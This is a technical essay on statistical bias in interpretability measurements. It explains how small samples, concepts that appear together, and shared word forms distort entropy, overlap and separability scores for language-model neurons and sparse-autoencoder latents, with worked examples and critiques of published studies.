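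*Bias Analysis in Entropy Estimation* (Schürmann, 2018) describes a family of estimators, including Grassberger's, in which one adjustable setting can reduce the bias further. As the bias shrinks, the scatter eventually grows very quickly, and Schürmann concludes that no single setting is best for every purpose. *On Generalized Schürmann Entropy Estimators* (Grassberger, 2021) shows that a separate setting for each category can remove the bias completely. But finding the right settings requires knowing the true distribution, which is already enough to compute the entropy directly.

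### Estimating the unseen concepts

The Chao–Shen estimator first estimates the coverage, the total true share of the concepts that have appeared so far, as one minus the fraction of firings that are the only firing on their concept. If many concepts have appeared only once, there are probably others that haven't appeared yet. In the table, four of the ten firings are the only one on their concept, so the estimated coverage is 0.6.

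The estimator then multiplies every observed share by the coverage. The dogs' share falls from 0.6 to 0.36 and each stray concept's from 0.1 to 0.06. It then divides each concept's contribution to the entropy by the probability that a concept with that share would appear at least once in ten firings. For a share of 0.06 this probability is 46 per cent, so each stray concept's contribution is multiplied by about 2.2 to account for similar concepts that didn't appear. The corrected entropy is 1.84 nats.

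The formula works only if at least one concept appears more than once. About 81 per cent of the time, a random neuron's five firings fall on five different concepts, in which case the estimated coverage is zero and the formula gives no answer.

### Shrinkage and Bayesian estimators

A Bayesian estimator starts with a prior, an assumption about which distributions are likely before seeing data. The simplest version adds a fixed pseudo-count to every concept, as if the neuron had already fired on each one. With a pseudo-count of 1, a perfect dog detector that has fired five times scores 3.81, almost the maximum. After 500 firings, all on dogs, it still scores 0.65 rather than 0.

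Archer and colleagues explain that a fixed pseudo-count amounts to a strong prior belief about the entropy. With 50 concepts and a pseudo-count of 1, the prior puts the entropy at 3.50 nats, give or take 0.07, before any firings are observed. When firings are few, this prior largely determines the estimate. The stated uncertainty is also too narrow, because it comes from the prior rather than the evidence.

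The NSB estimator, named after Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek, averages over many pseudo-counts, weighted so that every entropy is about equally likely before any data are seen. However, its estimate depends on repeated firings on the same concept, which a small sample may not contain.

Shrinkage lets the data decide how strong the assumption should be. Hausser and Strimmer (2008), in *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator*, mix the observed shares q(c) with equal shares of 1/C for all C concepts. The weight on the equal shares is

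λ = (1 − Σ q(c)²) / ((N − 1) Σ (q(c) − 1/C)²),

up to a maximum of 1. For the table, λ is 0.18 and the entropy is 2.08. A perfect detector has λ = 0 and keeps its score of 0. But if five firings fall on five different concepts, λ reaches 1 and the score is 3.91. That is correct for the random neuron, but a neuron that responds equally to ten concepts has a true entropy of 2.30, and it produces the same pattern about 30 per cent of the time.

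| Method | Entropy of the ten-firing table |
|---|---|
| Plug-in | 1.23 |
| Miller–Madow | 1.43 |
| Grassberger | 1.73 |
| Pseudo-count of 1/50 | 1.73 |
| Chao–Shen | 1.84 |
| Shrinkage | 2.08 |
| Pseudo-count of 1/2 | 3.58 |
| Pseudo-count of 1 | 3.77 |

Such a wide range means that ten firings don't determine the entropy, and choosing a method largely amounts to choosing the answer.

Hausser and Strimmer compared nine estimators on simulated data with 1,000 categories and between 10 and 10,000 observations. Chao–Shen, NSB and shrinkage were accurate for all four types of distribution, while plug-in and Miller–Madow were the worst on three. Pseudo-counts of 1/2 and 1 did very well when the categories had broadly similar shares, but failed completely when a few categories held nearly everything. Selective neurons most resemble the second case, so these pseudo-counts are a particularly bad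 choice for finding them.

### Firings in proportion to concepts

Jiao and colleagues credit Paninski with showing that the worst-case error of the plug-in and Miller–Madow estimates does not shrink to zero when the number of firings and the number of concepts grow in proportion to each other.

The random neuron's bias depends on the number of firings per concept. With one firing per concept, the plug-in estimate is about 0.57 nats too low whether there are 50 concepts or 50,000, and the Miller–Madow correction still leaves it about 0.26 nats too low. With 15 firings per concept, the plug-in estimate is only about 0.03 nats too low, even before correction.

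According to Jiao and colleagues, the best known estimators are roughly as accurate with N observations as the plug-in estimate is with N ln N, ignoring constant factors. No fixed pseudo-count gives the same advantage.

### The same problem in spike trains

Neuroscientists met this bias decades ago, when they tried to measure how much a nerve cell's spike train, its sequence of electrical pulses, reveals about what an animal sees. They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

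I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y).

Mutual information is the sum of two variables' entropies minus the entropy of their pairs of values. There are more possible pairs than values of either variable alone, so the plug-in estimate usually underestimates the pair entropy the most, and subtracting it makes the mutual information estimate too high. If an experimenter shows ten pictures once each and the cell produces ten different spike patterns, the estimate is ln 10, the maximum, even if the patterns are random.

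Treves and Panzeri (1995), in *The Upward Bias in Measures of Information Derived from Limited Data Samples*, calculated the average size of this bias for recordings from the mammalian cortex. Panzeri and Treves (1996) developed the approach of estimating and subtracting the bias. Paninski later showed that estimates could remain badly biased after such corrections when data were scarce, and that standard confidence intervals greatly understated the error.

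A later paper, *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity*, studied mouse brain cells that respond to the animal's location. In its simulations, where the true value was known, the upward bias was larger for cells that fired less often. Rarely active neurons and SAE latents have the same problem, although their entropy scores are biased downwards.

### Corrections tested on ReLU networks

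*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) compares four corrections on small artificial networks. A ReLU neuron outputs zero when its input is negative and otherwise outputs the input unchanged, so each neuron is either on or off. The study treats the on–off pattern of all neurons up to a given layer as a category and estimates the mutual information between it and the correct class label.

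The networks classified synthetic points, breast cancer records or handwritten digits, and the estimates used 114 to 10,000 inputs held out from training. The study groups its results by occupancy, the number of distinct patterns divided by the number of inputs. At an occupancy near 1, almost every input has its own pattern, so the pattern appears to identify the label perfectly whatever the network has learned. The table shows the average number of bits each correction subtracted across 138 combinations of dataset, architecture, input size and layer. The group with occupancy above 0.3 includes the group above 0.9. Chao–Wang–Jost is a later coverage-based method.

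| Occupancy | Miller–Madow | Grassberger | Chao–Shen | Chao–Wang–Jost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 0.114 | 0.029 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Above 0.3 | 3.739 | 0.067 | 0.139 | 0.185 |
| Above 0.9 | 5.403 | 0.006 | 0.054 | 0.065 |

At low occupancy, every correction was smaller than the typical variation between training runs, 0.148 bits, so the plug-in estimate was already adequate. At occupancies above 0.3, Miller–Madow lowered the average estimate from 2.586 bits to −1.153 bits. This failure is easy to notice because mutual information can't be negative. The estimate falls so far because the correction grows with the number of patterns multiplied by the number of classes. With ten classes and a separate pattern for every input, it subtracts about 6.5 bits, nearly twice the 3.3 bits that the labels contain.

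The other corrections gave no visible sign that they had failed. At occupancies above 0.9, they left the estimates within 0.07 bits of the maximum. They correct the entropy of the patterns and the entropy of the pattern–label pairs separately, and these two corrections almost cancel when nearly every input has its own pattern. The variation in plug-in estimates between training runs also fell as occupancy rose, from 0.148 bits in the lowest group to 0.002 in the highest. The least accurate estimates were therefore the most consistent, so agreement between runs is not evidence of accuracy.

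Corrections can also change rankings. The study compared its estimates for 15 digit-classifying networks with those from a common alternative that sorts activations into bins. With 30 bins, the correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.82 before the Miller–Madow correction and −0.89 after it.

These figures don't apply directly to the entropy of a single neuron, because calculating it doesn't involve subtracting one entropy from another. For a single neuron, Miller–Madow is the correction that can fail without a visible sign, since it adds less than half a nat however large the bias is. In both cases, a small correction doesn't mean that the error is small.

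### Errors that are not counting noise

These methods all assume that the N observations are independent draws from the neuron's true distribution over concepts. If a latent fires on 50 patches of each photograph and a researcher counts patches, no concept will have a count of one. Chao–Shen will then estimate 100 per cent coverage, even if the latent fired on only three photographs. Counting photographs instead fixes this. Activation mass is harder to correct, because Chao–Shen and Grassberger's estimator need whole-number counts.

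When a top-k list is longer than the number of exemplars for a concept, it violates the correction's assumption, and no statistical correction can fix that. With five exemplars per concept and a list of 20, Miller–Madow raises the perfect dog detector's average score from 2.48 to 2.81, further from the true value of 0. The score rises because the correction counts the 15 non-dog inputs on the list as evidence that the neuron responds to many concepts.

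Concepts that always appear together cause another error that a statistical correction can't remove. If every dog in the dataset is on a lead, and "lead" is also in the concept set, a perfect dog detector's firings divide equally between the two labels and its entropy is ln 2, or 0.69. Miller–Madow corrects only for counting noise, so with 1,000 photographs it changes this entropy by less than 0.001.

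## How does the number of exemplars distort overlap scores?

With few exemplars per concept, overlap scores usually make neurons look more selective than they are, because lists of top neurons and activation distributions differ too much between concepts. More data corrects both errors. But the simplest overlap score, which counts any activation as a response, also has the opposite problem, because with enough data it makes nearly every neuron seem to respond to every concept.

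### Counting any activation as a response

Suppose a neuron fires at random on 1 per cent of inputs, and counts as active for a concept if it fires on at least one of the concept's n exemplars. The probability that it fires on none of them is 0.99ⁿ, so it counts as active with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The table shows the results for the earlier set of 50 concepts. The last column is for a noisy dog detector that fires on every dog and on 0.2 per cent of other inputs, so about 91 per cent of its firings are on dogs.

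| Exemplars per concept (n) | Chance that the random neuron counts as active for a given concept | Active concepts, random neuron | Active concepts, noisy dog detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 5 | 2 |
| 50 | 39% | 20 | 6 |
| 100 | 63% | 32 | 10 |
| 500 | 99% | 50 | 32 |

Both neurons are the same in every row, yet a researcher with ten exemplars per concept would call the dog detector nearly selective, while one with 500 would call it highly polysemantic.

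Fereidouni and colleagues report a score of this type alongside their lists of top neurons. They measure what fraction of the SAE latents active for at least one concept are active for every concept. They don't apply the score to the language model's own neurons, which are all active on every input. The fraction was lower for the SAE with about 65,000 latents than for the one with about 16,000 on all five datasets. They conclude that a larger SAE can assign more distinct latents to concepts.

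But latents in the larger SAE also fire less often. On average, 93 of its latents are active at once, compared with 116 in the smaller SAE, so the average firing rates are about 0.14 and 0.7 per cent. Suppose every latent fired at random at these rates, and a researcher had 100 exemplars of each of four concepts. About 7 per cent of the active latents in the smaller SAE would be active for all four concepts, compared with less than 0.1 per cent in the larger one, even though neither SAE would contain any selective latents. With 10,000 exemplars per concept, both figures would be close to 100 per cent. The study's datasets have far more than 100 exemplars per concept, but firing rates vary between latents. A latent that fires on one input in 10,000 would fire only about three times per concept, even with 30,000 exemplars of each.

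A minimum firing rate stops the score from growing with the dataset. In a separate experiment, Fereidouni and colleagues ignore latents that fire on less than 10 per cent of a concept's exemplars. With 100 exemplars, the random neuron would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing this test. But with ten exemplars, a single firing is 10 per cent, so the threshold has no effect.

### Overlap expected by chance

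Most overlap scores instead compare lists of a fixed size, such as the top 30 per cent of neurons for each concept. Two such lists will have some members in common even if chance alone determines who is on them. If each list holds a fraction f of the neurons, a neuron on the first list has probability f of also being on the second, and the expected Jaccard index is about

J = f² / (2f − f²) = f / (2 − f).

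Two lists that each contain a random 30 per cent of the items will share about 30 per cent of their members, giving a Jaccard index of about 0.18. If each list contains 2 per cent of the items, the index expected by chance is about 0.010.

Overlap can be expressed as a share of each list or as a Jaccard index, and the two are easy to mix up. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) found that any two languages shared, on average, one-sixth of their top 500 neurons for a concept. That is 17 per cent of each list but a Jaccard index of only 0.09.

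A small Jaccard index can be far above chance. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) searched 9,216 neurons and listed those that help to identify text written by each of several language models. The lists for different models had an average Jaccard index of 0.073, about 24 times the chance value of 0.003. The lists for MPT and GPT-2 shared 12 neurons, whereas random lists of that size would share about a third of a neuron on average.

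Overlap can also be below chance. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) compared the top 2 per cent of neurons for different languages in three models. The highest overlap index was 0.0029, which the paper describes as near zero. Random lists would score about 0.010, so the language lists had less than a third of the chance overlap. For biomedicine and elementary science, the index was between 0.0115 and 0.0162. The paper also calls this low, but it is slightly above chance.

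*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) shows how to test whether an overlap exceeds chance. If two lists of ten units are drawn at random from the same layer, the number they share follows a hypergeometric distribution. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, two such lists would share two or more neurons about 0.4 per cent of the time. An overlap of two neurons, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.11, would therefore be statistically significant.

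This test assumes that every neuron is equally likely to be on a list. A significant result rules out that assumption, but the assumption could fail for several reasons. The shared neurons might respond specifically to both concepts, or they might be strongly active on every input. Two news topics might also share word forms that activate the same neurons.

### Neurons that are on every list

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports an overlap of more than 60 per cent between GPT-2's top-30-per-cent neuron lists for positive and negative film reviews, which is clearly too large to be explained by chance. A GPT-2 layer has 768 neurons, so each list has about 230, and two random lists would have about 69 in common, give or take six. If the reported figure is a share of each list, the lists have more than 138 neurons in common, twice the chance level. If it is a Jaccard index, the overlap is more than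 three times the chance level.

The paper ranks neurons by the average size of their activation, ignoring its sign. A neuron that is always around −50 will therefore be near the top of both lists, even if its activation is unrelated to whether a review is positive. If chance determines the rest of each list, about 120 such neurons, or 16 per cent of the layer, would be enough to produce an overlap of 60 per cent. A Jaccard index of 0.6 would require about 22 per cent.

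Language models do contain neurons like this. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) found that the same neurons in GPT-2 Medium have unusually large activations whatever the input. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found neurons with extreme activations on most inputs in the last layer of many models, and attributed them to the models' tendency to predict common words. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a few such neurons dominate standard measures of how similar two representations are.

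These extreme neurons are too rare to explain the GPT-2 result alone. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* counts a neuron as extreme if its activation is in the top 1 per cent of all activation values on more than half of inputs, so at most 2 per cent of neurons can qualify, or about 15 in a GPT-2 layer. The rest of the 120 would have to be neurons with more moderate activations that still reach the top 30 per cent for every review.

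*Neurons Speak in Ranges* provides evidence on both sides. It examined neurons that were in the top 5 per cent for all four topics in AG News, a collection of news articles. One of them, neuron 675, had almost the same activation distribution for every topic, as an always-high neuron would, but neuron 480's distributions were partly separate. The paper also used a dataset of texts labelled with emotions, and set the activations of the top 30 per cent of neurons for each emotion to zero. GPT-2's accuracy fell by 74 percentage points on the targeted emotion and by only 10 points on the others. The two falls would have been similar if most of those neurons had the same role for every emotion. These results don't show how many of the shared neurons for film reviews are diffuse.

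One solution is to rank neurons by how much their average activation differs between classes, which keeps neurons that are always highly active off the lists. Another is to compare overlaps with each other. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for each of 46 tasks and tests whether tasks from the same domain overlap more than tasks from different domains. Neurons on every list add to both kinds of overlap, so they can't create a difference on their own.

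### Lists made from few exemplars

So far, we have treated the lists as exact. In practice, a researcher ranks neurons by their average activation over n exemplars, and the ranking is noisy when n is small.

If every neuron in a layer has exactly the same true average activation for dogs as for cars, the true lists are identical and their overlap should be 100 per cent. The table gives the overlap a researcher would measure between top-30-per-cent lists in this case. It assumes that activations follow a normal distribution, noise is independent between neurons, and a neuron's activation varies three times as much between exemplars as the true averages vary between neurons.

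| Exemplars per concept (n) | Share of each list in common | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 0.21 |
| 10 | 54% | 0.37 |
| 100 | 81% | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 94% | 0.88 |

With one exemplar per concept, the overlap is barely above the 30 per cent expected by chance, so the dog and car lists look almost unrelated. A researcher could easily conclude that the layer has separate neurons for dogs and cars when it has none. When there is less noise, the overlap approaches 100 per cent with fewer exemplars, but it is always too low in a layer like this one.

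Noise moves the measured overlap towards the chance level. If dogs and cars truly had no top neurons in common, noisy lists would still show some overlap. This is a smaller problem when lists are short, because chance overlap is then close to zero.

### Selection rules that keep lists apart

*Psychological Concept Neurons* (Harada and Hamada, 2026) divides overlap by its chance value, which avoids the problem of comparing raw scores. The paper studies how language models represent the "Big Five" personality domains, such as extraversion and agreeableness. Its probing dataset is a standard personality questionnaire with 60 statements, 12 per domain.

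For each neuron in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Harada and Hamada sort the 60 statements by activation. They calculate the neuron's average precision for each domain, which is high when statements from that domain are near the top. The top 10 per cent of neurons by this score form the domain's list. For every pair of domains, the Jaccard index of the two lists was "far below" the value for random lists, about 0.053. They interpret this as evidence that the model has largely separate neurons for each domain.

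They also point out that their rule selects neurons that distinguish one domain from all the others, not ones that respond to two domains together. This caveat is important because the rule can produce low overlap even if the neurons have nothing to do with personality. If statements about extraversion happen to take most of the top 12 places, fewer are left for statements about agreeableness, so a neuron that scores well on one domain tends to score badly on the other.

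This effect is easiest to calculate for a simpler score, the average rank of a domain's statements. The average ranks of the five domains add up to a constant, so if neurons rank the statements at random, the scores for any two domains have a correlation of −0.25. The top-10-per-cent lists for two domains would then have a Jaccard index of about 0.02, roughly 0.4 times the chance value. Average precision gives more weight to the highest places, so the exact figure would differ, but a statement in one of those places would still keep statements from other domains out of it.

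A better comparison would therefore keep the selection rule and shuffle the domain labels of the 60 statements, instead of using random lists. Harada and Hamada provide other evidence that their neurons carry information about the domains. When they changed the activations of 30 per cent of the neurons in one layer, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations switched to the intended domain more than 80 per cent of the time for some domains. That supports the claim that these neurons matter, but it doesn't establish that each domain has its own neurons.

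### Distances between small samples

*Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) explains that the Jensen–Shannon divergence is a kind of mutual information, measuring how much a single activation reveals about which concept it came from. It therefore has the same upward bias that neuroscientists found in their recordings.

The bias follows from the formula for the divergence, which is the entropy of the average distribution minus the average entropy of the separate distributions. Suppose a researcher sorts activations into B bins, with n activations for each of k concepts. The plug-in estimate of each separate entropy is too low by about (B − 1)/2n. The average distribution combines all kn activations, so its entropy is too low by only (B − 1)/2kn. Subtracting one from the other makes the divergence too high by about

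(B − 1)(k − 1) / (2kn) nats.

With 20 bins and 50 activations for each of two concepts, this bias is 19/200, or 0.095 nats (about 0.14 bits), even if the neuron has the same distribution for both concepts and the true divergence is zero. Taking the square root, as Fereidouni and colleagues do, turns 0.14 bits into a distance of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Activations per concept | Expected divergence (bits) | Approximate distance |
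|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| 500 | 0.014 | 0.12 |
| 5,000 | 0.0014 | 0.04 |

The square root makes the distance shrink slowly. Reducing it by a factor of ten takes 100 times as many activations.

The problem also arises outside neural networks. *Denoising Diffusion Monte Carlo Electron Densities with Physically Informed Variance Stabilization* (2026), a physics paper, derives the expected divergence between two noisy histograms with the same underlying distribution. *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails* (2015) drew pairs of samples from a single distribution and measured the divergence between them. When the distribution had many rare categories, as word frequencies do, the bias fell more slowly than 1/n because new categories kept appearing as the samples grew. The bias would also fall more slowly for a neuron whose activations have a long tail of large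 values, if the researcher adds bins to cover them.

### Are sparse autoencoders really more selective?

Fereidouni and colleagues used this distance, which they call a separability score, to compare SAEs with two language models, Gemma-2-2B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Two of their five datasets label individual words, by part of speech or by type of name. The other three label whole texts by news topic (AG News), emotion or encyclopedia category (DBpedia). The emotion dataset has 16,000 training examples, and the others have 100,000 or more. The table gives the average score over all neurons or latents in a layer. A higher score means they are more selective.

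| Model or SAE | Latents active at once | Part of speech | AG News | Emotions | DBpedia | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | – | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
| SAE, 16,000 latents | 285 | 0.425 | 0.567 | 0.389 | 0.543 | 0.511 |
| SAE, 16,000 latents | 116 | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| SAE, 65,000 latents | 197 | 0.549 | 0.626 | 0.407 | 0.644 | 0.537 |
| SAE, 65,000 latents | 93 | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |
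| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 0.367 | 0.366 | 0.291 | 0.436 | 0.325 |
| SAE for DeepSeek-R1 | – | 0.597 | 0.698 | 0.643 | 0.718 | 0.698 |

Every SAE scored higher than its language model on every dataset. Among SAEs of the same size, the one with fewer active latents always scored higher. Fereidouni and colleagues conclude that sparsity makes concepts easier to separate.

Small samples could produce a similar pattern. The separability score appears to exclude zero activations, because it has a special rule for latents whose activations all belong to one concept, and no latent would meet that condition if zeros counted. A latent that rarely fires would then have few activations to compare, even in a large dataset.

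AG News has 30,000 training texts for each of its four topics. A neuron or latent with the same activation distribution for every topic has a true score of 0. With 20 bins, such a neuron would score about 0.01 if it were active on every text. Such a latent in the smaller SAE, firing on 0.7 per cent of texts, would have about 210 activations per topic and score about 0.16. One in the larger SAE, firing on 0.14 per cent of texts, would have 42 activations per topic and score about 0.35.

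If we subtract this bias from the squared scores for AG News, the sparsest SAEs of each size would drop roughly from 0.650 to 0.63 and from 0.709 to 0.62, while Gemma's own neurons would stay at 0.366. The SAEs would keep their advantage over the language model, but the larger SAE would lose its advantage over the smaller one. This estimate assumes that every latent fires at the average rate. Latents that fire less often have a larger bias, so the SAEs' remaining advantage could also be overstated.

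However, sample size can't be the whole explanation. Latents in the larger SAE with 197 active at once fire on about 0.3 per cent of inputs, less than half as often as those in the smaller SAE with 116 active. Their scores should therefore have a larger upward bias, but the smaller SAE scored higher on three of the five datasets. The result for the emotion dataset is also hard to reconcile with the calculation. An average latent in the sparsest SAE would fire only about 22 times across the dataset's six categories, so unsmoothed histograms would give almost any latent a score close to 1. The average was 0.446, the lowest of that SAE's five scores.

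Two details might explain this. Fereidouni and colleagues describe a way to smooth histograms, which would reduce the bias if they also used it for the separability score. Alternatively, many latents may not fire on any of the texts. If those latents score 0, they would pull the average down, so small datasets would inflate some scores and deflate others. That might also be why the score on SST-2, a dataset with only two categories, fell from 0.386 to 0.219 with the larger SAE in the first version of the study. The published version doesn't include SST-2.

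### Perfect scores from one or two firings

The special rule, which gives a latent a perfect score when all its activations belong to one concept, also affects latents that fire more than once. With four equally common concepts, two random firings belong to the same concept a quarter of the time, and three do so one time in 16. Among random latents that fire twice on average, about 41 per cent of those that fire at all would receive a perfect score. For latents that average ten firings, the figure is 0.2 per cent.

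The rule therefore matters only for very rare latents, but an SAE can have many of them. Removing latents with fewer than ten firings would largely solve the problem. Fereidouni and colleagues describe a much stricter filter, the 10 per cent minimum firing rate, but only for their experiments on erasing concepts. They don't mention a filter for the separability score.

This difference affects how strongly the erasure experiments can support the score. Fereidouni and colleagues measured the precision of each erasure as the fall in accuracy on the target concept minus the average fall on the other concepts. With their own method on AG News, precision was 0.35 for Gemma's neurons and 0.60 for the sparsest large SAE. Across models, SAEs and datasets, average precision correlated with the separability score at 0.77 for methods that only partly suppress activations and at 0.66 for switching neurons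 off completely.

Part of this correlation may reflect the gap between SAEs and language models, since SAEs do better on both measures. The filter also limited erasure to latents that fire on at least 10 per cent of a concept's exemplars, while the separability score averages over a whole layer, in which the typical latent fires far less often. The experiments are good evidence that frequently active latents can separate concepts, but they don't test the rare latents, whose scores are the most likely to be too high.

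## When do concepts that appear together make a neuron look polysemantic?

A neuron that responds to only one concept looks polysemantic when a second concept often appears in the same inputs. If 40 per cent of the sofa photographs in a dataset also show a dog, a neuron that detects dogs will fire on many of the sofa photographs, and most scores will count this as a response to sofas. Detecting the mistake requires photographs of sofas without dogs, and a small dataset may contain very few.

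### How a response leaks from one concept to another

Call the concept that the neuron detects A and the other concept B. The neuron's hit rate is the share of inputs with A on which it fires, and its false-alarm rate is the share of inputs without A on which it fires. If B itself makes no difference to the neuron, its response to B is

P(A|B) × hit rate + (1 − P(A|B)) × false-alarm rate,

where P(A|B) is the share of B's exemplars that also contain A.

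Suppose the dog detector has a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02, and 40 per cent of the sofa photographs contain a dog. The detector then fires on 37 per cent of the sofa photographs (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.372), but on only 2 per cent of those without a dog.

A leak of this size can change how a researcher classifies the neuron. Suppose the concepts are dog, sofa, car and tree, and no car or tree photograph contains a dog. If no sofa photograph contained a dog either, the entropy of the dog detector's firing rates would be 0.30 nats. The leak raises it to 0.74 nats. A neuron that responds equally to two concepts and to nothing else scores 0.69 nats, so the pure dog detector looks more polysemantic than this two-concept neuron.

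Overlap scores have the same problem. In a layer with many dog detectors and few sofa detectors, dog detectors will fill much of the list of top sofa neurons, so the dog and sofa lists will share many members.

### Ruling out a second meaning

Suppose a researcher has ten sofa photographs, four with dogs and six without. The neuron fires on all four with dogs and none of the others, as a pure dog detector would. But a neuron that fires on a fraction r of dogless sofas would also fire on none of the six with probability (1 − r)⁶. This probability is 5 per cent when r is 0.39, so the six photographs are consistent with a true response rate of up to 39 per cent (a one-sided 95 per cent limit).

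A single firing wouldn't show that the neuron is polysemantic either, because a pure dog detector with a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent has an 11 per cent chance of firing at least once on six sofas without dogs.

To lower the limit to 10 per cent, a researcher needs 29 exemplars of B without A, none of which activates the neuron. If one of them does, the researcher needs 46. The total number of exemplars of B required to find that many depends on how often B appears with A, and in photographs two concepts can appear together nearly always. *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (Singh, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) drew attention to skis and people in COCO-Stuff, a large collection of labelled photographs. A replication, *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2021), gives a corrected count of 2,180 training images that show skis with a person and only 29 that show skis without one.

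| Share of B's exemplars that contain A | Apparent response to B of a pure A detector | Exemplars of B needed, on average, to find 29 without A |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 29 |
| 40% | 37% | 48 |
| 90% | 81% | 290 |
| 98.7% (people in ski photographs) | 89% | 2,209 |

Ten ski photographs chosen at random would all contain a person about 88 per cent of the time. When they all do, no analysis of a neuron's activity on those photographs could show whether it responds to people or to skis.

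### Labels that overlap in meaning

Skis and people are different things that appear in the same scenes. Other labels appear together because they mean nearly the same thing, or because one includes the other.

*From Knots to Knobs* (Spišák, Peška and colleagues, 2026) reports several examples from a film recommender. They trained an SAE on the recommender's internal descriptions of users' tastes, then labelled its latents with tags that viewers wrote for films. One latent was the top match for "superhero", "super-hero" and "comic book", and another for "space action", "space adventure" and "classic sci-fi".

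Spišák and colleagues think the SAE more likely failed to separate the three space concepts because of vague tags and one very popular film than because it was too small. The first *Star Wars* film has all three tags and accounts for more than 0.6 per cent of all tag assignments, in a dataset of about 40,000 films. Their method adds up each latent's activations over the films with a given tag, giving more weight to films that viewers tagged more often. A latent that responds strongly to *Star Wars* therefore scores higher for all three tags. Even if each tag has hundreds of films, only films with one tag and not the others can separate the concepts.

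When one label includes another, some of the examples needed to tell them apart can't exist. No photograph can show a spaniel that isn't a dog, so a dog detector responds to "spaniel" at its full hit rate. Photographs of other breeds can still show whether the neuron responds to dogs in general or only to spaniels.

La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, give a rough idea of how often related labels compete. They labelled the neurons of an image classifier twice, first using hand-drawn object outlines and then using outlines from a segmentation model, which divides an image into labelled regions. For the strongest activations, the two sets of explanations shared only 56 per cent of their labels. La Rosa and Gilpin attribute mismatches in 12 per cent of concepts to differences in the level of detail or inconsistent outlines, as with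 "mountain" and "hill". Another 17 per cent involved concepts that appeared together in more than half of the relevant images. Some near-synonyms, such as "cushion" and "pillow", remained separate because the dictionary used to merge labels didn't connect them.

### Several labels on one input

Labels usually describe a whole input, but a neuron may respond to only part of it. A news article about a football club's debts could be labeled both "sport" and "business". If a neuron fires on the club's name, a score computed on whole articles will associate the neuron with both topics.

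For images, researchers can reduce this problem by labelling regions. La Rosa and Gilpin compare the pixels where a neuron is active with the pixels that belong to each concept, so a response to a dog doesn't count towards the sofa beside it. Outlining objects by hand is expensive, but explanations based on their segmentation model's outlines fitted the neurons about as well as those based on human outlines. The model did make mistakes, such as labelling vertical tanks as arcade machines. Even perfect outlines can't separate two properties of the same region, such as "dog" and "brown".

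Scoring directions in activation space instead of single neurons has the same problem. A concept activation vector is a direction that researchers fit to examples of a concept. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) uses the term "concept entanglement" to describe a vector that represents a related concept as well as its labeled one. Anyone who uses such a vector to measure a network's sensitivity to the labeled concept will unknowingly include the effect of the related one.

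### Shared word forms

In text, a neuron may look polysemantic because two concepts share a word. For example, a neuron that detects the word "bank" fires in articles about lenders and articles about rivers, so it may appear to combine finance with geography. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) tested how much of the overlap between concepts comes from shared words.

They took 407 nouns and verbs from SemCor, a collection of sentences in which people have marked each word's meaning. Each had two clearly different meanings, with 5 to 15 sentences for each meaning, about ten on average. They then paired sentences in a two-by-two design that varies the word and the meaning separately.

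| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" as a lender, in two sentences | "bank" as a lender and "bank" as a riverside |
| **Different word** | a word and its synonym | two unrelated words |

For every pair, Ait Hou and Hwa recorded the neurons' activations at the target word and measured how similar the two sets of activations were. They tested nine language models with between 110 million and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). In all nine, activations were more similar for pairs with the same word but different meanings than for pairs with different words but the same meaning. In the largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for the same-word pairs and 0.076 for the same-meaning pairs.

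They also calculated a lexical contribution ratio, which is the gap between those two conditions divided by the gap between the most similar condition (same word, same meaning) and the least similar (different word, different meaning). A positive ratio means that sharing a word produces more overlap than sharing a meaning. In GPT-2, the ratio fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. It stayed above zero in every layer of every model. The main result also held for 20 nouns in sentences from Wikipedia.

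Some of this overlap is inevitable, because the word itself is the network's input at that position. Ait Hou and Hwa calculated a ratio of 0.71 for the word vectors that enter GPT-2's first layer. The ratio then rises slightly to 0.74 but is 0.63 or lower in every later layer, so most of GPT-2 reduces the overlap it receives, although Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the network amplifies it. GPT-2 also processes text from left to right. In "the bank was muddy", it processes "bank" before "muddy", the word that settles the meaning, so no neuron could respond to the intended meaning at "bank".

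### Do sparse autoencoders separate word meanings?

Ait Hou and Hwa applied the same idea to SAEs. They called a latent "sense-blind" for a word if it fired for both meanings and its average activations for the two differed by less than half a standard deviation. Between 18 and 36 per cent of the latents active for a word were sense-blind, depending on the layer and model. For GPT-2, an SAE with about 128,000 latents did no better than one with about 32,000.

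With ten sentences per meaning, these figures include some errors. If activations follow a normal distribution, a latent whose true averages differ by one standard deviation has about a 13 per cent chance of appearing sense-blind. With five sentences per meaning, the chance rises to about 20 per cent.

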